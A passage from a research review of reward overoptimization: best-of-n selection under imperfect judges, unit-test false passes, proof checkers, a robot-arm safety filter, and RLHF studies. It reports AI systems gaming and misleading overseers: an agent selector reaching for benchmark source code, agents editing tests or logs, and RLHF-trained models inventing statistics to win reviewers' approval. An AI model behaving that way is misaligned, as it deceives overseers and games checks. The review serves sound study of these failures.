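Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to data without deriving them. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks all possible answers to a prompt by score and considers the average quality at each percentile. A larger n draws the winner from higher in this ranking. At n = 64, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1%. As n grows without limit, the winner's average quality approaches that of the very highest-scoring answers. Quality must therefore eventually fall if those answers are worse than what some moderate n delivers, but it can't fall if answers keep getting better all the way up the ranking.

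Khalaf and colleagues had earlier proved a related theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". The title overstates the result, since the theorem allows true quality to rise forever as n increases, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The theorem rules out more than one turn, but Gui and colleagues show that the curve can turn as many times as true quality does across the percentiles of the judge's scores. If a judge is reliable up to the 99th percentile, badly wrong from there to the 99.99th and reliable again above that, quality can rise, fall and rise again as n increases.

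As n grows, the quality of the selected answer depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. When the errors are independent of quality, an answer with an enormous score could be a good answer with a large error or a poor answer with a slightly larger one. If the errors follow a bell curve, each extra point of error is much rarer than the last, so the good answer is far more likely, and quality keeps rising with n. If each extra point is rarer by a constant factor, the good answer is more likely by a fixed ratio, and quality levels off above the average. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are only a little rarer than large ones, an enormous score is almost no evidence of quality, and quality falls back to that of a randomly chosen draft.

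Under these assumptions, selection can at worst lose its gains and end up no better than random choice. It can do worse than random, as in the table above, only if the judge's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Gui and colleagues prove that selection can do worse than random even with normally distributed errors.

### Correct answers against wrong ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies a similar idea to problems with definite answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. This depends mostly on the average scores of the two groups when there are few samples, and on which group has more extreme high scores when there are many.

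If both groups' scores follow bell curves, more samples keep helping as long as the correct answers have the wider spread, or an equal spread and a higher average. Accuracy rises and then falls if the correct answers score higher on average but the wrong ones vary more. The two groups' best scores draw level at about

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)² )

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose the averages are 1 point apart and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. At 1.25 it comes at about 3,000, and at 1.1 at about 5 × 10^21, which nobody will ever draw. The fall is equally certain in all three cases, but in the last it has no practical importance.

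Even when more samples keep helping, they help less with an imperfect judge than with a perfect one. A perfect judge fails only when the pool contains no correct answer, so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with n. If the judge is imperfect and scores follow a bell curve, that chance shrinks only roughly as a power of n.

Yano and colleagues used six openly available reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a wider spread, which eventually makes accuracy fall as n grows. They take this as evidence that such falls are common. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks and found them rare. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, all involving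 writing code. Accuracy with one reward model peaked at n = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points at n = 32.

These findings are compatible. Gui and colleagues had 32 responses per prompt in that test, while Yano and colleagues had 10,000. The effect of a slightly wider spread among wrong answers can take thousands of samples to appear. A modest n is therefore often safe with current reward models, except for code, but a test at n = 32 is weak evidence about n = 10,000. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a fall was mathematically certain but still hadn't begun at n = 512.

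Best-of-n also works inside agents, where a selector model picks the next action from several candidates at every turn. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) checks whether this encourages cheating, such as editing the tests or reading the reference solution. A judge model labelled only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as cheating, with no significant increase under best-of-n. In one of them, the selector chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's source code because it reasoned that the expected answer was probably defined there. The low total is reassuring about this amount of selection, but we would also expect few cases if the generator rarely proposes cheating.

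### How hard to select

A developer who knows that too much selection can hurt still has to choose n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a better way of answering. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/n + √n × ε

C measures *coverage*, and is small if good answers are common in the generator's ordinary output and large if they are rare. ε is the judge's typical error on that output. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make a badly misjudged answer more likely, though at most n times as likely. The average squared error among winners can therefore be up to n times as large, and the typical error up to √n times as large.

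Even if a judge's typical error is only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and covers the whole scale at n = 10,000. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues prove that it is roughly accurate for some judges. With C = 10, the best compromise is n ≈ 160, which leaves a shortfall of around 0.19. A better method could reduce this to about 0.03.

Both C and ε are hard to measure. Aouad and colleagues offer a rule based on M, the number of comparisons used to train the judge, which developers do know. Their theoretical model predicts that gains grow as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL divergence allowed during selection. To test the prediction, they repeated Gao's design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected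 from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

The peak gold score for each proxy, reached at the best n, rose linearly with √(log M), which explained 97–99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% when added noise changed a third of the labels. A plain log M fitted almost as well, and very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the square root is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

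Those returns are very poor, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. According to the theory, K should be set near log(pM), where p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In best-of-n, n should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. If p were one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons would include 300 relevant ones, enough to support an n of about 800. Nobody has measured p, so these numbers are only an illustration. Still, a developer who multiplies n by a hundred without collecting more judgements is searching among differences that the judge has not been trained to detect.

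Using more judges partly substitutes for better data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious ways of combining several reward models greatly reduced overoptimization, especially with noisy labels. They didn't eliminate it, because all the models miss some of the same faults.

### Softer selection

Instead of limiting n, a developer can pick among the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. In *soft best-of-n*, each answer's chance is proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs ordinary best-of-n with a random number of samples. It comes close to the theoretically best trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence, and has only one setting to tune.

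HedgeTune, their method for choosing these settings, finds the point at which more selection stops raising true quality. In one experiment, they deliberately made a judge's scores misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Soft selection with the best λ then gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test with trained proxies, soft selection reached the peak true reward and stayed there as n grew. When a proxy was always at odds with the gold model, the best λ was zero.

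But HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers. A developer can get these from an expensive judge or from people, but only if the scorer can recognise the faults. If the people calibrating it would also have passed the pothole answer, HedgeTune will recommend selecting more strongly for it.

Gui and colleagues compared soft selection with a simple cap on n, applied only where a test on separate data showed that the top-scoring answers were bad. Compared with always using n = 32, the cap gained 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations, and soft selection gained 0.68. In the six combinations with bad top-scoring answers, both gained about 9 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing where the judge fails, and either remedy works once that is known.

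Yano and colleagues try to do without true scores. Their system fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far, treats the higher curve as the scores of correct answers, and stops sampling when it estimates that wrong answers are about to start getting the top scores. With a reward model especially prone to this problem, stopping early improved accuracy and saved computation on the datasets where accuracy would otherwise have fallen. Where accuracy was still rising, it could only reduce the gain. The method also assumes that correct answers score higher on average, so it would fail with a judge that scored wrong answers higher.

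### Pessimism and caution

Huang and colleagues call their own remedy inference-time pessimism. It computes a threshold from a batch of scores, then accepts each new answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A parameter β controls how strict the selection is. If scores run from 0 to 1, no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

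This ceiling is an advantage over best-of-n for rare faults because it stays fixed as the system draws more samples, while the ceiling for best-of-n rises with each one. Huang and colleagues prove that their method achieves the best guarantee possible in their framework, and that the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the method needs roughly 300 samples, compared with about 160 for best-of-n. The developer also has to choose β, and its ideal value depends on the same unknown quantities as before.

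Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this treats all unusual answers alike and so gives up too many good ones. Their method, caution, gives each answer its own penalty. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so they subtract its prediction error from the score. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching states it can't predict.

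They tested it on answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model, with n up to 512. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard has a mixture of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
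|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removes most of the fall in accuracy and raises the peak. It requires two extra network passes per answer, which roughly doubles the computation needed for scoring, and these passes can run in parallel. On the other two tests, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. This result reflects the weakness of the reward model as much as the value of caution, since choosing by the model's score at n = 512 gave almost no correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard.

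Yu and colleagues' examples show that the penalty responds to how familiar an answer looks. The reward model ranked one wrong answer first out of 1,000, though it was long, worked through the problem in numbered steps and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. It also moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Familiarity was a good guide to correctness here because correct answers usually looked alike.

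For a veto filter, the same penalty would help against objection-suppressing outcomes that look strange. It would do nothing about an ordinary-looking timetable with a fault hidden in the room numbers, and it would penalize an excellent plan for being unusual.

### The kinds of silence these experiments cover

These experiments mainly test one reason an overseer might stay silent, which is failing to see a fault. The tornado answer won because the proxy didn't detect that it was bad. Some results, such as the long wrong answer with careful steps, look more like persuasion. But a reward model produces only a number, so there is no way to separate missing a mistake from being persuaded that it doesn't matter, a distinction that is important when the overseers are people.

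Reward models also don't get tired, so the one that Aouad and colleagues used would give the last of 8,192 responses the same score if it came first. No response could switch that judge off, delay it or change the score it recorded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of exploiting a judge into four levels: superficial features such as length, shortcuts such as invented reasoning, manipulation of the judge's own biases, and interference with the surroundings, such as rewriting tests or altering logs. Among the experiments here, only the agent study made the fourth level possible, because the tests could be edited. The falling beam belongs to that level, so an overoptimization curve can't be used to estimate how often selection would favour it.

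## Pass/fail filters and the errors they miss

A veto is a yes-or-no verdict on a single candidate. A judge that ranks candidates can become less reliable as the pool grows, because the answers it overrates collect at the top. A pass/fail check with a fixed standard avoids this problem because it treats the thousandth answer to a question exactly as it would have treated the first. If the system keeps the first answer that passes, 999 earlier failures don't make that answer more likely to be wrong. But some wrong answers still pass, and drawing more answers doesn't help the check catch them.

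### Drawing until something passes

Programmers check code with *unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. A model can write a program, run the tests and try again until every test passes. With enough attempts, this removes every error the tests catch, but the model also stops if a wrong program passes them.

Accuracy can again be no higher than the share of accepted answers that are correct. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the two extremes: a perfect check brings accuracy to 100%, and a check whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness leaves it unchanged.

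The method raised hopes that cheap models could match expensive ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let an openly available model attempt each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, up to 250 times. The share of problems with at least one passing attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

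Brown and colleagues also found that the tests for 11.3% of the problems were flaky, meaning that the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next. Resampling gives wrong programs more chances to pass by luck, though leaving those problems out barely changed the results. In another set, CodeContests, they found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

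These false rejections raise the share of bad work among what passes, just as human reviewers do when they veto good candidates. The harm is easy to overlook because the model can try again.

### Why hard problems produce more false passes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this with a simple model, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. The 58% of programming exercises that Llama solves at least half the time count as easy, and its programs for them are correct 87% of the time. The other 42% count as hard, and its programs for those are correct 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of the wrong ones.

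A hundred attempts at an easy exercise produce 87 correct programs and 13 wrong ones. About three of the wrong ones pass the tests, so fewer than 4% of the accepted programs are wrong. A hundred attempts at a hard exercise produce 13 correct programs and 87 wrong ones. About 22 of the wrong ones pass, so 63% of the accepted programs are wrong. The tests miss about a quarter of the wrong programs in both cases, but there are many more wrong programs when the exercise is hard.

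The same figures give the following results when the model may keep trying up to a limit. The last column covers only the programs accepted on the final permitted attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | False pass | Nothing accepted | Wrong among those accepted on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 42% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 58% |
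| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 63% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | – |

The remaining exercises get harder with each attempt, but the model and the tests don't get worse. Easy exercises usually pass the first time, so hard ones make up 83% of those that reach a second attempt and 97% of those that reach a third. A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to distrust whatever finally gets accepted. Someone who sees only whether the tests passed gets the opposite impression, because the pass rate climbs from 67% to 100%.

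The effect is limited when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that, compared with a check that never passes a wrong answer, an imperfect check lowers the success rate by at most N × f. Here N is the number of attempts and f is the average chance that a wrong answer passes. If f is 1%, the success rate falls by at most five percentage points over five attempts. If f is 25%, as in the example, the bound stops being useful after a few attempts.

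### What a false pass costs

Whether the extra attempts are worth making depends on how bad a false pass is. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1, no program as 0, and a false pass as a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They set no penalty for computation. They took 200 programs from each model for each exercise in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, shuffled them 1,000 times, and averaged the score for every limit from 1 to 200 attempts.

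At a cost of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models Stroebl and colleagues compared. Even with free computation, the best limit was often below ten. For some models, such as the Code Llama family, false passes increased only gradually with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher at low costs. They couldn't explain the difference.

The figures for Llama 3.1 8B show why the limits are so low. Per hundred exercises, a first attempt yields 55.9 correct programs and 11.0 false passes, so it is worth making if a false pass does less than about 5 times as much harm as a correct program does good. A second attempt adds 8.5 correct programs and 6.1 false passes, which lowers the threshold to about 1.4. For a third attempt, the threshold is about 0.7. The model should therefore stop after two attempts if the harm equals the good, and after one if the harm is twice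 the good. If the harm is ten times the good, nobody should use the model for this.

These thresholds are only as accurate as the estimate of how much harm a false pass does, and Stroebl and colleagues have no measurements of that harm in practice. A bug in a script that someone will run once does almost no harm, while a security hole in a bank's software could easily outweigh the benefit of a thousand correct programs. The calculation also assumes that nobody catches the false pass later. If a colleague reviews the code and finds half of the remaining bugs, each false pass does roughly half as much harm.

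### Weaker and stronger models

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often accepted programs are wrong by checking them with more thorough tests than the filter used. These tests came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to two standard sets of exercises. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on the first set and 50 on the second, kept those that passed the ordinary tests, and ran them against the fuller ones.

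In one exercise, the task is to write a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that also rounded each number down to a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. The ordinary tests used only whole numbers, so the program passed. Other incorrect programs that passed the ordinary tests failed on an empty list or took far too long on large inputs.

Weaker models' accepted programs failed the fuller tests more often, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. This limits how much resampling can help. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

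Iyengar found in the same data that the share of *wrong* programs that pass the ordinary tests is higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the previous finding, despite the apparent conflict, because a strong model makes fewer but subtler mistakes. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 3% of its accepted programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 12%.

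Replacing a weak generator with a strong one therefore improves the accepted work but makes the check worse at catching the remaining mistakes. A developer who measured how many of last year's model's mistakes a set of tests caught will overestimate how many of this year's it catches. If the check is a reward model that accepts anything scoring above a threshold, the developer can compensate by adjusting the threshold, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 reward models. This fell to 9 of 19 after each threshold was adjusted to accept 90% of each generator's correct answers.

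### How common false passes are in current coding work

The models in these experiments are old, and HumanEval exercises are only a few lines long. More recent measurements vary widely, mostly because the tests differ.

False passes are rare when tests are thorough. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 repaired programs to LeetCode, a programming site with its own full set of hidden tests. The programs had all passed their earlier tests but differed from the known solution. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%.

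Larger software projects usually have weaker tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 patches (changes meant to fix a bug) that the original tests had wrongly passed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain projects in the benchmark to review AI-written patches as if deciding whether to adopt them. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of those patches may have worked, since maintainers also care about how code is written. The tests' rejections were more reliable than their approvals. In a smaller sample covering 27 bug reports, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found only one where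 the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would have accepted.

The weakest checks are those that coding agents run on their own work. *FeatureArc* (2026) asks agents to extend a program in stages. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's final code passed its own tests, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. By these figures, roughly 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the wrong ones passed the agents' own tests, so those tests are almost useless as a filter. An agent that misunderstands a request will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

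Running the right tests helps, but less than one would expect. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which a coding agent had stopped to test its work and got a pass. In about half of them, the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests, yet 28% of those patches still failed. Stopping at a false pass usually did little harm, though. Between 25% and 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a faulty patch, but only 2–6% went on to produce a good one. In the rest, stopping at the false pass lost only the knowledge that the patch was bad.

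Better tests can catch many false passes, but not all of them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found 484 false passes in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents, and generated new tests that rejected 264 of them. To keep each new test fair, the study required it to accept every other patch that had passed the original tests and wasn't a known false pass. Tests were hardest to repair on the tasks where they had failed most completely. On most of the 81 tasks that the study couldn't improve, every accepted patch except the reference solution was wrong, so there were no such patches to check a new test against.

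### Making the check stricter

If a check produces a score, its operator can raise the pass mark. Dorner and colleagues show that this eventually brings back the problems of ranking. As the pass mark rises, fewer answers pass, and accuracy approaches the same limit that best-of-n approaches as n grows. That limit depends only on the highest-scoring answers.

You can't tell from a trial with a lenient pass mark what accuracy a check will approach as the mark is raised. Dorner and colleagues prove that two checks can give identical results up to some level of strictness, after which one approaches perfect accuracy and the other approaches zero. Under a common assumption about how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, accuracy can't fall as the check gets stricter, but it may still level off or rise to 100%.

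A strict filter can also lower the success rate when there are few candidates. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of bugs with one attempt and no filter. The figure dropped to 25.1% when a model checked each patch and rejected anything it scored below 0.5, because the check threw away correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy was to use no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. Here a wrong patch counts as no worse than no patch. If it is much worse, the filter can be worth using even for a single attempt.

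### Proof checkers

The limit on resampling disappears if the check never passes a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues call this kind of check an oracle. For example, Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, comes with a checker that verifies every logical step. False rejections only waste time, because if a model submits a million proofs of a theorem and one passes, the theorem is proved.

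The checker is a program, so it can have bugs. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), recent versions of Lean fixed four faults in its logic that people had found with the help of AI. An AI agent turned one fault into two ways of proving a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. But these came from deliberate attempts to break the checker, which is very different from a model stumbling on such a fault while trying to prove something else.

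A more ordinary risk is that the checker verifies a proof of the wrong statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated theorems from 50 research papers into Lean. People wrote and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them, which the team corrected before publishing. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, has needed 511 such corrections.

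*AI4SLT* (2026), which formalised part of statistical learning theory in Lean, calls a successful proof of a misstated theorem its most dangerous kind of failure. In its three examples, which are less serious, the misstated theorems were false, so the AI agent kept failing to complete the proofs, and a person eventually found the mistakes by constructing counterexamples. When a misstatement makes a theorem trivially true, the proof succeeds, so there are no failed attempts to alert anyone to the mistake.

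For most things people want to veto, the hard part is writing the statement to be proved. Software could prove that a school timetable has no room clashes. It could prove that every pupil can reach every lesson only if someone had included stairs in the definition of reaching a lesson. The software would never pass a timetable that broke a written rule, but it would miss every fault that no rule covered.

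### A safety filter for a robot arm

A filter often removes the candidates that look unacceptable, then picks the best of the rest. The second step brings back the effect of pool size, which a plain pass/fail check avoids. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied this with a simulated robot arm.

The robot's model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as to put an apple on a plate, and proposes short sequences of movements. The experiment covered 60 task cases with safety rules, such as rules for grasping an object or for keeping clear of obstacles and human hands. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 candidate actions. A checker simulated the next five control steps of each one and gave it separate scores for safety and task progress. The robot then carried out the action with the best combined score.

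Khattar and colleagues added errors only to the checker's simulation, not to the robot's world. In one version, the predicted positions of objects were randomly off, typically by around 10 cm in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran every case ten times in each condition. The figures for the faulty checkers combine all three versions.

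| Share of runs | 1 candidate | 75 candidates, faulty checkers | 75 candidates, accurate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Finished the task safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |

On average, then, choosing among 75 candidates helped even when the checker was wrong about the world. The faulty checkers produced about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. That reduction is small enough that some of it may be due to chance.

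More candidates made results worse on some tasks. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulation, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75, and safe completion fell from 82% to 70%. On one task, placing a banana, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and each banana figure comes from only ten runs. They repeated the human-safety tasks with 18 runs per case, and violations rose again, from 13% to 20%.

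An unsafe action can be chosen because the checker predicts the violation but gives it too little weight against the predicted progress, or because the checker fails to predict the violation. To isolate the second error, Khattar and colleagues applied a safety-first filter to saved decisions from 40 of the 60 cases, using the checker with position errors. The filter discards every action with a predicted violation and picks the remaining action with the most predicted progress. It chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when there were five candidates, and in 161 out of at most 16,000 when there were 75.

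The rise comes from the second step, which picks the action with the most progress among those that looked safe. This favours actions that save time by passing close to an obstacle, and if the checker has the obstacle in the wrong place, some of those will hit it. A pool of 75 candidates contains more of these actions. If the filter had picked at random among the actions that looked safe, a larger pool would have made little difference in most decisions. Overall violations could still fall, because the larger pool also offered more alternatives to the dangerous actions that the checker did recognise.

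A stricter rule about predicted violations can't remove these choices, because the checker predicts no violations for them. If a safe action and an unsafe one produce the same predictions, any rule that uses only those predictions must treat them alike, so it can reject the unsafe one only by also rejecting the safe one. Such a rule can still make these mistakes rarer, and selecting less strongly for high scores did reduce violations somewhat. Telling the two actions apart requires information from another source, such as a second camera or a simulator with different errors.

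Khattar and colleagues used an accurate simulator to readjust the balance between safety and progress. Violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, but rose from 3.2% to 5.1% when it responded too weakly. The safety predictions from the checker with position errors were so poor that the best-fitting weight on them was zero, and violations rose slightly.

The count of 95 leaves out the decisions in which no candidate looked safe. There were 268 of these with five candidates, three with 30, and none with 50 or more. Some of the additional unsafe choices in larger pools may come from these decisions. If the first five actions all look dangerous, the robot is probably in a difficult position, and a later action that looks safe is more likely to be a false pass, like a program accepted on the third attempt. With five candidates, the robot would have had to stop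 or ask for help, but with 75 it always had an action that passed the filter. Khattar and colleagues didn't test whether stopping would have been safe.

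## People as the filter: persuasion, rare errors and fatigue

People who check an AI system's work can be wrong about what happened, as the robot arm's simulator was. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

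Unlike a simulator, people are persuaded by good arguments, overlook things they don't expect, and get tired. Any of these can stop someone from objecting to a fault they could have noticed. All of them raise the approval rate, but so does better work, so you can't tell from a rising approval rate alone whether the work has improved.

### Training a model to win approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to get higher scores from a reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

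The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, then argue for its choice. In APPS, a set of hard programming problems, it had to write a program that passed every unit test (an average of 34 per problem).

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate training runs. They built one from people's verdicts on arguments about these passages, and the other from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to build a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.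 This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between reviewers.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

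| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, so the extra approvals can't be due to better work. The last row covers only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the reviewers were less accurate than chance.

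The reviewers put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71–90% of reviewers, depending on the run, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

After training, the model's outputs got past the reviewers' usual checks. The untrained model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model argued consistently and backed its wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers gave up reading them and relied on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of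 the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, and had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and approvals of wrong answers grew far less than before. On the reading questions, the control rewarded only the choice of answer, so the arguments remained unconvincing and reviewers often said they weren't sure. On the programs, reviewers became more confident and better calibrated.

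The control suggests that the flawed reward caused the harm, not reinforcement learning as such. It also poses a problem for anyone who uses approval to measure progress, because approval rose more when the work stayed the same than when it improved.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found the training unrealistic. It cut each story to under 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut and uncut versions and judged that 86–88% of the cut ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. The language model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the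 model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and a newer language model, giving both the full stories and having the language model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original result therefore seems to depend on the older model or on the lack of step-by-step reasoning.

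The programming experiment had milder faults. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers don't have time to check everything. That is reasonable to study, but the paper didn't mention it.

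Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their findings don't overturn its main measurement, that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. But the experiment now shows that a model's wrong answers become more convincing when it can't find the right answer and training rewards approval anyway, not that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large. The hard programming exercises in the resampling experiments were similar, in that most of the accepted programs were wrong because the model wrote so few correct ones. The same could happen with any task beyond the model's ability, however long its prompts are.

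*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On political questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. This is weaker evidence about approval, because the responses may also have improved in ways that deserved a higher rating.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

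Persuasion can also increase without any change to the model if something selects its most persuasive replies. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments that tested this directly, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

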